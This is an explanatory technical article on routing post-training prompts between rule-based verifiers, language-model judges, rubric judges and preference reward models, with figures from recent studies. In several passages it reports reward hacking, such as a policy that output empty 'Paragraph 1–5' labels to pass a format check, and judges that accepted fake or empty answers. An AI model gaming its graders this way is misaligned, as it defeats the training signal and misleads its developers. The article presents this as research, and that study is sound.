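# Routing training prompts between rule-based verifiers and learned reward models

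## What reward routing is and why post-training needs it

Reward routing is the step in training a language model that determines how to score the model's response to each prompt. A short program can check the answer to a sum but not a letter of advice, so developers usually score responses like the letter with a second model trained on human choices to predict what people prefer. A pipeline that trains on both kinds of prompt has to send each one to a suitable scorer, because the wrong scorer may give a score that has little to do with the quality of the response.

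Routing is part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, describes three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example responses. Then direct preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to shift the model towards the better one in each pair. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and learns only from the scores they receive. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the score the reward. Here, a grader means anything that turns a response into a reward.

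### How a reward changes the model

In each training step, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, which differ because it samples words at random, and a grader gives each response a reward. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes repeating this cycle on the same questions, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes. A systematic grading error on one question therefore affects training repeatedly.

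Many current pipelines compute the update with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to score. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. The comparison yields the advantage, a measure of how much better a response scored than expected. For a group of responses with rewards r, the advantage of response i is:

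Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the prompt is an arithmetic problem and the policy writes four responses, two right and two wrong, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives each right response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones, with limits that stop the policy from moving too far in one step.

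The advantages depend on how the standard deviation is computed. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, dividing by three instead of four inside the square root turns ±1 into about ±0.87. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, because four equal rewards have a standard deviation of zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The division also gives more weight to lopsided groups. With one right response out of four, the right one receives +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias that can't be fixed without a drawback, since removing the division weakens the signal from hard prompts that the policy only occasionally gets right. Groups are usually larger than four. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the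 report on a recent NVIDIA model, used 16.

Because the advantage is relative, routing can use a grader without a meaningful absolute scale, but the grader must put the responses to one prompt in the right order. If the grader in the example rejects one of the two right answers because of an unexpected format, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The rejected answer's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58, and the update makes a correct response less likely.

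### Where the two kinds of reward come from

Scoring responses with a learned model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied RLHF to a broad range of written instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote example responses and ranked the model's outputs. The team trained a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer, then used PPO to train the policy to raise the reward model's score. This type of grader is called a preference reward model, and it needs no reference answer.

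The method suited what users asked for. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from users of OpenAI's interface, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and 11.2% asked it to brainstorm. Closed question answering, classification and extraction, the categories most likely to have one right answer, together made up 8.0%.

The other tradition got its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a rule-based verifier, a program that gave 10 points to a verifiably correct response and 0 to any other. The 29,946 training prompts were 7,473 school arithmetic problems, 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 14,973 instructions with a checkable constraint, such as a required number of paragraphs. Training on them raised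 the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model, already at 93.5%, did not improve.

Researchers were rewarding correct answers in mathematics before the term RLVR existed. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. But RLVR also covers tasks with no single true answer, such as programming problems, where unit tests can pass many different correct programs. A prompt can therefore be checkable without a reference answer. Having a reference answer also doesn't guarantee that a rule can check the response, as one of the examples below shows.

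Developers now commonly use both rule-based verifiers and learned reward models, and *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as examples. Developers can run the two kinds of grader in sequence. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning across many task environments at once, and RLHF as a separate part of the recipe. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* puts mathematics, code, safety, chat and instruction following into a single stage. Its report calls the whole stage RLVR, so the label doesn't show which grader scored the chat prompts. When a training batch mixes arithmetic and conversation, the pipeline needs a router, a component that chooses the grader for each prompt or response.

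### Why one grader does not serve every prompt

A rule-based verifier gives the same answer the same score every time, uses almost no compute, and lets developers know exactly what they are rewarding. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning, advises making tasks verifiable wherever possible, but acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be made verifiable. *DARL* (2026), which looks for ways to train without verifiers, makes the broader claim that people cannot write rules for natural-language answers that vary widely and depend on context.

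A preference reward model can score a response to any prompt, but it may reward how the answer looks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models over-reward verbosity, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. This bias can outweigh correctness. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on a benchmark built to set style against substance, and they picked the better response 52.5% of the time on average, close to chance.

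Lambert and colleagues tried adding the two scores together, which could remove the need for a router, but on GSM8K the verifier alone did better and the combined reward produced noisier results. This is one experiment on one dataset, but it fits the arithmetic of GRPO. When the scores are summed, the learned score can only add differences among responses that are equally right, or shrink the gap between right and wrong responses.

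Both kinds of grader are open to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing the task better. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) traces the problem to loopholes in reward models, in verifiers, and in tasks with so few possible answers that a guess can earn the reward. In an example from the *Tülu 3* report, a model trained on checkable constraints was asked for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs separated by dividers. It returned the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" and nothing about the pen. The researchers did not class this run as over-optimised. They reported that another run, with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, produced output with no meaningful content.

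Two other graders fall between the program and the preference model, and both use a language model as a judge. A reference-based judge decides whether a response agrees with a reference answer. A rubric judge marks a response against a written list of criteria, and the pipeline combines the marks into one reward. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, rubrics extend training to tasks where correctness isn't simply yes or no, but they depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

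### Four example prompts

Four prompts show where the difficulty lies.

| Prompt | What a program can check | Grader it suits |
|---|---|---|
| A. "What is 17% of 2,350?" | The whole answer, 399.5 | Rule-based verifier |
| B. "Summarise this article in exactly three bullet points" | The number of bullet points | Rule-based verifier for the count, rubric judge for the summary |
| C. "What caused the 2008 financial crisis?", with a reference answer | Very little, since good answers differ in wording | Reference-based judge |
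| D. "Write a condolence letter" | Nothing that matters | Preference reward model |

Prompts A and D are the easy ones to route. For A, the program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 399.5, ignoring the reasoning before it. Pipelines often make extraction easier by telling the policy to put its final answer in a marked box. D has no reference answer and no useful rule. Tone, tact and length all matter, and people can compare two letters more easily than they can define a good one. The preference reward model is therefore the natural choice, perhaps with a rubric beside it, although a bias towards lists and length would lead it to favour a letter unsuited to a bereaved reader.

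Prompt B is hard to route because code can check only part of what it asks for. The words "exactly three" look like the constraints in the *Tülu 3* training set, and a router that relies on them would send the prompt to a program that counts bullet points. Three empty bullets would then earn full marks, as in the pen example. A preference reward model, on the other hand, may score a fluent summary in five bullets above an adequate one in three. *VerIF* (2025) compared ways of checking whether a response follows its instructions, using a benchmark in which the grader must pick the better of two responses. Code was more accurate on hard constraints such as length and keywords, a language model was more accurate on soft ones, and the two together did much better than either alone. So B needs two graders for the same response, and if the router can choose only one, part of the response will be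 graded badly.

Prompt C is hard for a different reason. Its record has the same form as A's, a question and a stored answer, so a router that checks only for a reference answer will send both to string matching. Suppose the reference for C names the housing bubble and subprime lending. A sound response might lead with bank leverage and weak regulation, and even one that gave the same causes would almost never use the same words. String matching would reject all four responses in a group, good and bad, so every advantage would be zero.

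A reference-based judge handles the wording better. Yin and colleagues used a small model of this type for questions from the web, some of them on economics and history. It compares the policy's final answer with the reference and gives 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it can't find a final answer. This design assumes that a response has a final answer, which an explanation of a financial crisis may not. Agreement with the reference also can't establish that the reference chose the right causes, or whether a response that adds another cause is better or worse.

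### What a builder needs to know

Anyone who builds or evaluates such a pipeline needs to know how to distinguish checkable prompts from those that only look checkable. The simplest method is to go by the dataset a prompt came from, which works for A and D. B and C need a finer method, such as a verifiability classifier, a model that predicts from the prompt whether a rule can check its answers reliably.

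It is also unclear how much harm misrouting does, meaning sending a prompt to a grader that cannot score it properly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. If that holds for routing mistakes as well as for noisy verifiers, careful routing may not be worth the effort. The pen example is a reason for caution, because the check worked as written and the policy still learned to leave out the content.

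It is also unclear whether a policy trained on a mixture of rewards is better than one trained with a single grader throughout. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the rewards separately, and found that a preference reward model without access to reference answers produced most of the gain in mathematics that a rule-based verifier did. A single learned grader is therefore a serious alternative to routing.

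## The graders to choose from and the errors each makes

How often each grader is wrong, and in which direction, partly determines whether one learned grader could replace several and make a router unnecessary. A false positive rewards a bad response, and a false negative rejects a good one. Many studies report these errors as precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the grader accepts. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall. Nearly all the figures below were measured on fixed sets of responses, before any policy had trained against the grader.

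### Rule-based verifiers that match answers

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) describes answer matching as three steps. The program extracts the answer from the response, converts it to a standard form, and compares it with the reference. Prompt A asks for 17% of 2,350, and its reference is 399.5. If the policy writes 399.5 in the box, every step is trivial. If it writes "$399.50", the verifier accepts the answer only if it strips the currency sign and compares numbers instead of characters. The sign can also confuse extraction, because a dollar sign marks the start of a formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for mathematics. If the policy writes "about 400", the program has to drop a word to find the number, which is 0.125% too high. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.01% rejects it, while one that rounds to whole numbers accepts it. Rejection is right here because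 the question asks for an exact figure, but no single tolerance suits every question.

Xin audited four verifiers of this kind on 4,990 reference answers. Two were settings of Hugging Face's math-verify library. The third was a string normaliser descended from the DeepSeekMath code, and the fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numeric match within a tolerance, then a symbolic comparison. Xin rewrote each reference in ways that cannot change its meaning, so every rejection is a false negative by construction and needs no adjudication. The string normaliser accepted 95.2% of the rewrites, the cascade 87.3%, math-verify in its default LaTeX setting 79.9%, and math-verify restricted to plain expressions 53.8%. Most of the failures had trivial causes. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default setting's failures, and a full stop after the answer could turn an acceptance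 into a rejection.

Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle, so the four percentages come from somewhat different cases. About 2,000 of the references were synthetic, and without them the range narrows to between 57.5% and 88.3%. Policies also don't produce the rewrites in equal proportions, so the percentages don't translate directly into a false-negative rate for a training run. The choice of settings still matters a great deal, since the two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the same pairs.

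The cascade fell short for a different reason. It failed to parse some of the answers, so it returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites, all of which it accepted. A pipeline that scores a parsing failure as 0 turns a software fault into a false negative, so it is worth logging these failures separately from rejections. The cascade also produced false positives when the reference answer was large. Its numeric tolerance is one part in 10,000, which allows an error of about 0.04 when the reference is 399.5 but an error of 1 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller.

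*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on real model responses to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labeled whether each response matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. On responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three widely used verifiers had precision of at least 0.99 on every mathematics dataset. Their recall was lower, and it fell sharply on general-science questions from a dataset that also covers fields such as finance.

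| Verifier | Mean recall, four mathematics datasets | Recall on the hardest of the four | Recall on general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mostly string matching) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math (parses LaTeX) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (parses LaTeX) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

One of the wrongly rejected answers was 45° where the reference was π/4. Another was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4". A better parser might accept the second, but a verifier would need the question to accept the first, because 45 and π/4 are equal only as angles. Recall also tended to be lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more elaborate answers. A verifier validated on an early checkpoint may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers once training has made the policy much better.

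Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models re-examine 226,000 responses that a popular rule-based verifier had marked wrong on a large mathematics dataset. Both models judged the response correct in 38.5% of cases, and a manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, ahead of formatting and notation. Punctuation matters far more in Xin's audit, probably because its rewrites change only the form of an answer, whereas real responses also differ in wording.

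The 38.5% is compatible with a recall of 0.9 because it is a share of the verifier's rejections, while recall is a share of the correct responses. Suppose 850 of 1,000 responses are correct and the verifier's recall is 0.9. It rejects 85 correct responses along with all 150 incorrect ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. In mathematics, then, an acceptance from a rule-based verifier is strong evidence that a response is correct, but a rejection is weak evidence that it is wrong.

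Xin obtained 307,420 verdicts on five ordinary CPU machines, so computation is a smaller burden than collecting reliable reference answers and writing and maintaining the rules.

### Unit tests and format checks

Answer matching rejects some correct responses because it compares each response with a single stored answer, and its rules cover only some of the ways to write that answer. Unit tests usually make the opposite error and accept incorrect programs, because a program passes if it gives the expected outputs on the chosen inputs, even if it fails on others. For example, if a sorting function is tested only on the list 3, 1, 2, a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes.

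*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, collects several measurements of how tests accept wrong code. When researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. On another benchmark, MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that an extended set rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong, so this figure overstates the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are repairs to real software, a persistent attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. That figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary response is wrong but passes.

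The direction of error can reverse when a model writes the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote in one study were defective and rejected the correct patch. They conclude that the direction of error depends more on what the check examines and who built it than on whether the grader is a program or a model.

Format checks, like unit tests, cover only what they are written to test, so the bullet counter for prompt B checks only the number of bullets. Even a formal proof checker has this limit. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, certifies only the formal statement, so a valid proof can still answer the wrong question if someone has translated the problem into Lean incorrectly.

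Running code takes more work than comparing strings, because the pipeline needs an isolated environment for programs that may crash, loop forever or do damage. Writing thorough tests takes even more work.

### Reference-based judges

Many prompts have a reference answer that no rule can match reliably. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, analysed real exam questions and found that only 60.3% of mathematics problems, and 45.4% of questions across many subjects, had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. In their school mathematics data, reference answers averaged between 34 and 54 words, compared with one word in GSM8K. Their other dataset came from college-level multiple-choice exams in at least 48 subjects. They removed the wrong options, so the policy had to write its own answer.

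To grade these, they gave a language model the question, the reference answer and the last step of the response, and instructed it to output only 1 or 0. The binary reward is simply that output. They also defined a soft reward from the probability of the output token:

- if the judge outputs 1, the reward is the probability it assigned to 1;
- if the judge outputs 0, the reward is 1 minus the probability it assigned to 0.

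A verdict of 0 with probability 0.7 therefore gives a reward of 0.3. A soft reward can help with prompt C, on the causes of the 2008 crisis, because four responses that would all get 0 from a binary judge can still get different scores, and the policy can learn from the differences. How meaningful those differences are depends on how well the judge's probabilities track quality.

Su and colleagues compared a 72-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree, was above 0.86 in mathematics and above 0.88 across the other subjects. These scores are stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because two language models can make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

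Where a rule-based verifier works, a language-model judge may well be worse. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The verifier accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. The judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. The comparison covers only one judge on one benchmark, and the benchmark's short mathematical answers favour rules.

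Huang and colleagues found much better figures for judges, with precision between 0.94 and nearly 1 on the mathematics datasets. Different models explain part of the gap, but precision also makes a judge look better than it is when the policy is usually right. If 850 of 1,000 responses are again correct, a judge that accepts 90% of the correct responses and a third of the wrong ones accepts 765 correct and 50 wrong responses, which gives a precision of 0.94. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore check its false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses it accepts, on a set with plenty of wrong responses.

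*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides such a set. Experts labelled responses to 3,989 university-level or competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and 55% of the responses were wrong. Models trained as verifiers were more accurate than general-purpose models but missed valid variants of correct answers. General-purpose models accepted more variants, such as "sodium chloride" for "NaCl", at a higher risk of false positives. The best trained model scored 96.48% in chemistry, 91.78% in physics and 89.16% in biology. Its overall accuracy was 89.07%, below all three, so it must have done worse in mathematics, where rules are strongest.

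Judges can also accept responses that contain no answer at all. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B judged these responses correct 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of fake answers for 471 problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted one kind 77.9% of the time. Larger models accepted fewer fakes on average, but not in every case. Two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the fakes of any kind in the paper's main results. All of these tests attacked a fixed judge, so they don't show whether a policy would discover such responses in training.

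Every verdict takes a call to a language model, and a smaller judge saves money but loses some quality. Su and colleagues trained a policy to 62.7% accuracy in mathematics with a 72-billion-parameter judge and 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one. They then trained their own 7-billion-parameter judge on 160,000 verdicts from the larger one. Huang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter judge added 25.7% to training time when it checked only the responses a rule had rejected.

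### The policy's own probability as the reward

A pipeline can use a reference answer without a judge. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes the reward from the policy itself, on the idea that a good line of thought should make the right answer more probable. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer. The pipeline then replaces the answer with the reference and runs the whole text through the policy again to get the probability of each token of the reference. The reward is the mean of those probabilities.

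Averaging token probabilities with an ordinary mean keeps one unexpected word from dominating the reward, as it can with a geometric mean, which corresponds to the likelihood of the whole answer. Yu and colleagues compare two sets of token probabilities, (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), which differ only in the first token, as might happen when the policy favours a synonym there. The geometric means are 0.18 and 0.32, while the ordinary means are 0.54 and 0.55.

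Some reference answers are easy to guess without any reasoning, so Yu and colleagues subtract a baseline, which is the same mean probability computed when the policy gets the question but no reasoning. They then clip the result to between 0 and 1. Subtraction alone would have no effect under GRPO, because the baseline is the same for every response to a prompt, but clipping gives 0 to all responses whose reasoning made the reference less probable. Yu and colleagues also drop prompts whose responses all score about the same.

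According to Gupta and Joshi, this reward reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 against human labels on general questions, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a judge. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. It measures how well the reward orders responses, which GRPO requires, although GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. The known error is giving a correct paraphrase too little credit when the reasoning leads towards wording unlike the reference. The method needs a reference and a response whose answer the pipeline can separate from its reasoning. The only computation it adds is extra passes through a model that is already loaded.

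### Rubric judges

In the version of the rubric judge that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) use in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each criterion k has a weight wₖ, positive for something the response should contain and negative for a fault. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the criterion holds for the response and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is:

R = [ Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |wₖ| (over all criteria)

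Suppose the rubric for prompt C has three criteria: the response names subprime lending and the housing bubble (weight 5), explains how bank leverage spread the losses (weight 3), and cites an invented statistic (weight −2). A response that meets only the first criterion scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. A blank response scores 0.2, because it gets the 2 points for not citing an invented statistic.

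Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidate judges with the majority vote of three leading models on medical and science prompts. GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited a criterion in 4.1% to 5.5% of verdicts and wrongly refused credit in 2.4% to 3.2%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of medical verdicts and 19.8% of science verdicts. A smaller Qwen model did so in 37.1% of medical verdicts and 31.0% of science verdicts, and almost never wrongly refused credit. These are shares of all verdicts, so they aren't comparable with the MATH-500 rates above. The panel's majority vote is also only a stand-in for human judgement.

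Mahmoud and colleagues analysed wrong credits from their training runs and found three kinds of mistake in roughly equal shares. Judges credited a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, credited a claim that the response implied but never stated, or accepted a passage on the right topic that made a different point. A criterion that asks for one explicit thing should leave less room for all three.

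Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models against human labels on 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a long output, either a research report or the record of a coding agent's work. The score averages accuracy on criteria the output met and on criteria it failed, so random guessing scores 50. The best model scored 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding records, about level with the human annotators' 94.5 and 90.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6 on the reports.

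The judges in these data did not always lean towards acceptance. GPT-5.4 was strict on the coding records, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, and permissive on the reports. The three strongest judges made mostly different mistakes. The judge that is best on average may therefore be too strict or too permissive on a particular kind of prompt.

The careful method makes one judge call per criterion, so longer rubrics need more calls. Peng and colleagues tested putting several criteria into one call. This changed accuracy little on research reports, but on the much longer coding records every model lost accuracy once a call held four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Repeating each verdict and taking the majority helped up to about three to five votes, but voting can't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

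A rubric can produce a bad reward even when every verdict is right. If a response gives the right causes and then adds two nonsensical ones, it still gets full marks because the rubric has no criterion that penalises them. A stronger judge might correct a wrong verdict, such as crediting the second criterion above when a response merely mentions leverage, but only rewriting the rubric would fix the missing penalty.

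Mahmoud and colleagues tested for wrong verdicts and rubric faults separately. To find wrong verdicts, they kept the rubric fixed and compared the training judge with the panel. To find rubric faults, they compared strong judges that had the rubric with strong judges that did not. Even when the model was trained with their stronger judge, the judges with the rubric preferred the trained model while those without it preferred the original. This happened on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi.

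Other rubrics contain criteria that no grader can judge reliably. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, including requests for the "most up-to-date" information with no date attached. Their criteria came from published benchmarks that people had already validated, so a rubric that a model writes for a training set may well contain more such criteria.

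### Preference reward models

A preference reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or an AI model preferred. To turn these labels into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

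Training adjusts the reward model so that this probability is high for the response that won each comparison. If two versions of the condolence letter in prompt D score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred under the formula. If the scores differ by 2 instead of 1, the chance is 88%.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 10 to both letters' scores changes nothing, so no particular score means that a letter is good enough, and a builder learns little from comparing a letter's score with a summary's. For the same reason, a preference reward model has no false-positive rate until somebody sets a threshold. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which adjusts training for known error rates, uses a threshold to turn continuous reward-model scores into 0 or 1. Gupta and Joshi report that it found a 2.0% false-positive rate for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics,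 but that the model rejected 39.2% of correct responses. Moving the threshold would reduce one error but increase the other. For GRPO, a more useful test is how often the model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

A reward model's biases come from the comparisons it is trained on. It learns whatever separates winners from losers, and the labels don't record why a response won. If raters chose longer letters a little more often than shorter ones, the score rises with length even when the extra words add nothing. Other known biases, such as favoring agreement with the user, can enter the score the same way. A comparison between two wrong answers still produces a winner, so the model can learn to reward the more plausible mistake.

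The main expense of a learned reward model is collecting the comparisons used to train it. Scoring a response then takes one pass through the model and no written reasoning, so it usually takes less compute than using a judge of the same size.

### The graders compared

The table lists the two rule-based verifiers, answer matching and tests, separately because they err in opposite directions. It puts the policy's own probability beside the judges it could replace. The errors listed are the usual ones on fixed responses, and an individual grader may differ.

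| Grader | What it needs | Cost | Usual error | Prompts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier: answer matching | Short, reliable reference answer | Very little computation; work on the rules | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms | Numerical or short symbolic answers, such as A |
| Rule-based verifier: unit tests and format checks | Tests or a countable constraint | Isolated environment for code; writing thorough tests | Accepts responses that fail in ways nobody tested | Code; the bullet count in B |
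| Reference-based judge | Reference answer, which can be free-form | One language-model call per response | Accepts wrong answers, and sometimes empty ones | Questions with a definite answer in variable wording |
| Policy's own probability | Reference answer and a separable final answer | Extra passes through the policy | Gives paraphrases too little credit | Short free-form answers where a judge is too costly |
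| Rubric judge | Specific, checkable criteria for each prompt | Up to one call per criterion | Credits criteria that the response only partly meets; misses whatever the rubric omits | Explanations such as C; the summary in B |
| Preference reward model | Many labelled comparisons | One model pass per response, after costly data collection | Favours length, formatting and agreement | Open-ended writing such as D |

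## Deciding whether a prompt can be checked

A rule-based verifier is reliable only on certain prompts, so a pipeline has to identify them before the policy writes any responses. The word "verifiable" covers several conditions. A question may have one correct answer, but its reference answer may be wrong, or the reference may be correct but impossible for a program to compare with a response. Six tests distinguish these cases, and developers apply them with written filter prompts, small trained classifiers and trial solutions.

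### Six tests of a prompt

The question has to stand alone. If it refers to a missing table or an earlier conversation, the policy can only guess. Such questions are common in training data. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov et al., 2026) kept only the training questions that a classifier rated more than 90% likely to be answerable as written. This step removed 38% of the questions that a language model had written from exam textbooks and 70% of the questions from a publicly available finance dataset.

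The question also has to have only one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, and a lot of later filtering follows similar criteria. The paper's example of a bad question is where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct. The question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead.

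A rule-based verifier can check an answer only if the answer is short and a program can convert it to a standard form. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. They converted "$327,000" to 327000 and "60°" to 60. They dropped questions whose reference answer was "Isosceles triangle", because many other phrasings would be correct, or "AC = 4, BD = 4", because it contains two values.

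The answer must not change with time. Wei and colleagues replaced a question about a television character's partner with one about the partner in season 13. They didn't let writers just add "as of 2023", which they thought contrived. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a web-search agent, does accept a date or event that fixes the time. It rejects a question about the tennis player Frances Tiafoe's "current" record in finals and accepts one about his record after a named final in 2025. But a date doesn't always fix the answer. One of the paper's sample questions is about the world's population in 2025, and the answer depends on whose estimate the reference uses.

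A prompt can be checked only if the pipeline's code includes a checker that can handle its answer. The number parser in *Vero* can't read scientific notation, so Sarch and colleagues dropped reference answers written that way. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model for Indian university entrance exams, used a verifier that can read it. The same question can therefore be checkable in one pipeline and not in the other. A checker can also be too lenient. The *Aryabhata 2* verifier accepts a number within 1% of the reference or within 0.01, whichever allows more. For prompt A, whose answer is 399.5, it accepts anything from about 395.5 to 403.5. When the reference is 0.02, it accepts 0.025, which is 25% too high.

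Finally, the reference answer has to be right. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if a second person reached the same answer without seeing the first, and the two people's sources came from at least two different websites. They then had a third person answer 1,000 of the surviving questions and found real faults in 2.8% of them. One faulty question was about the year of an exhibition that had been held in two different years. Most training sets are checked much less carefully.

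The table applies the six tests to the four example prompts.

| Test | A. "What is 17% of 2,350?" | B. Summary in exactly three bullet points | C. "What caused the 2008 financial crisis?" | D. "Write a condolence letter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands alone | Yes | Only if the article is attached | Yes | Partly; it doesn't say who died |
| One answer | Yes | For the count only | No | No |
| Short answer that a program can normalise | Yes | For the count only | No | No |
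| Answer stable over time | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though historians may revise it | Not relevant |
| Checker exists | Yes | For the count only | Not a rule-based one | No |
| Reference answer right | Yes; arithmetic confirms it | The count needs none | Open to dispute | There is none |

A simple filter could still wrongly mark C as checkable, since C stands alone, concerns a past event and comes with a reference answer. B can't be given a single yes-or-no label, because its bullet count passes almost every test but its summary fails most of them.

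### Written filter prompts

The most direct way to apply the tests is to write them down and have a language model apply them to each prompt. Qu and colleagues give the model a question with its reference answer and list seven conditions:

- someone can understand the question without any context;
- the answer is a specific item such as a number, name, date or place;
- the question has only one interpretation;
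- it is clear what the question asks;
- the question isn't open-ended;
- the question isn't common sense;
- any reference to time is specific.

The model gives its reasoning on each condition, and the pair is kept only if it meets all seven. The conditions mostly match the tests above, but the one on common sense concerns difficulty, so Prompt A might fail it despite being as easy to check as any prompt.

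Qu and colleagues also tell the model to reject every yes/no and multiple-choice question, even though these are the easiest kinds for a program to check. Sarch and colleagues discarded datasets of binary questions too, because a model can guess the answers. If eight responses to a yes/no question are all guesses, about half will be right, and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning preceded the correct guesses. Developers disagree about multiple choice. *Vero*, *Aryabhata 2* and the finance project all treat it as checkable, although a guess among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

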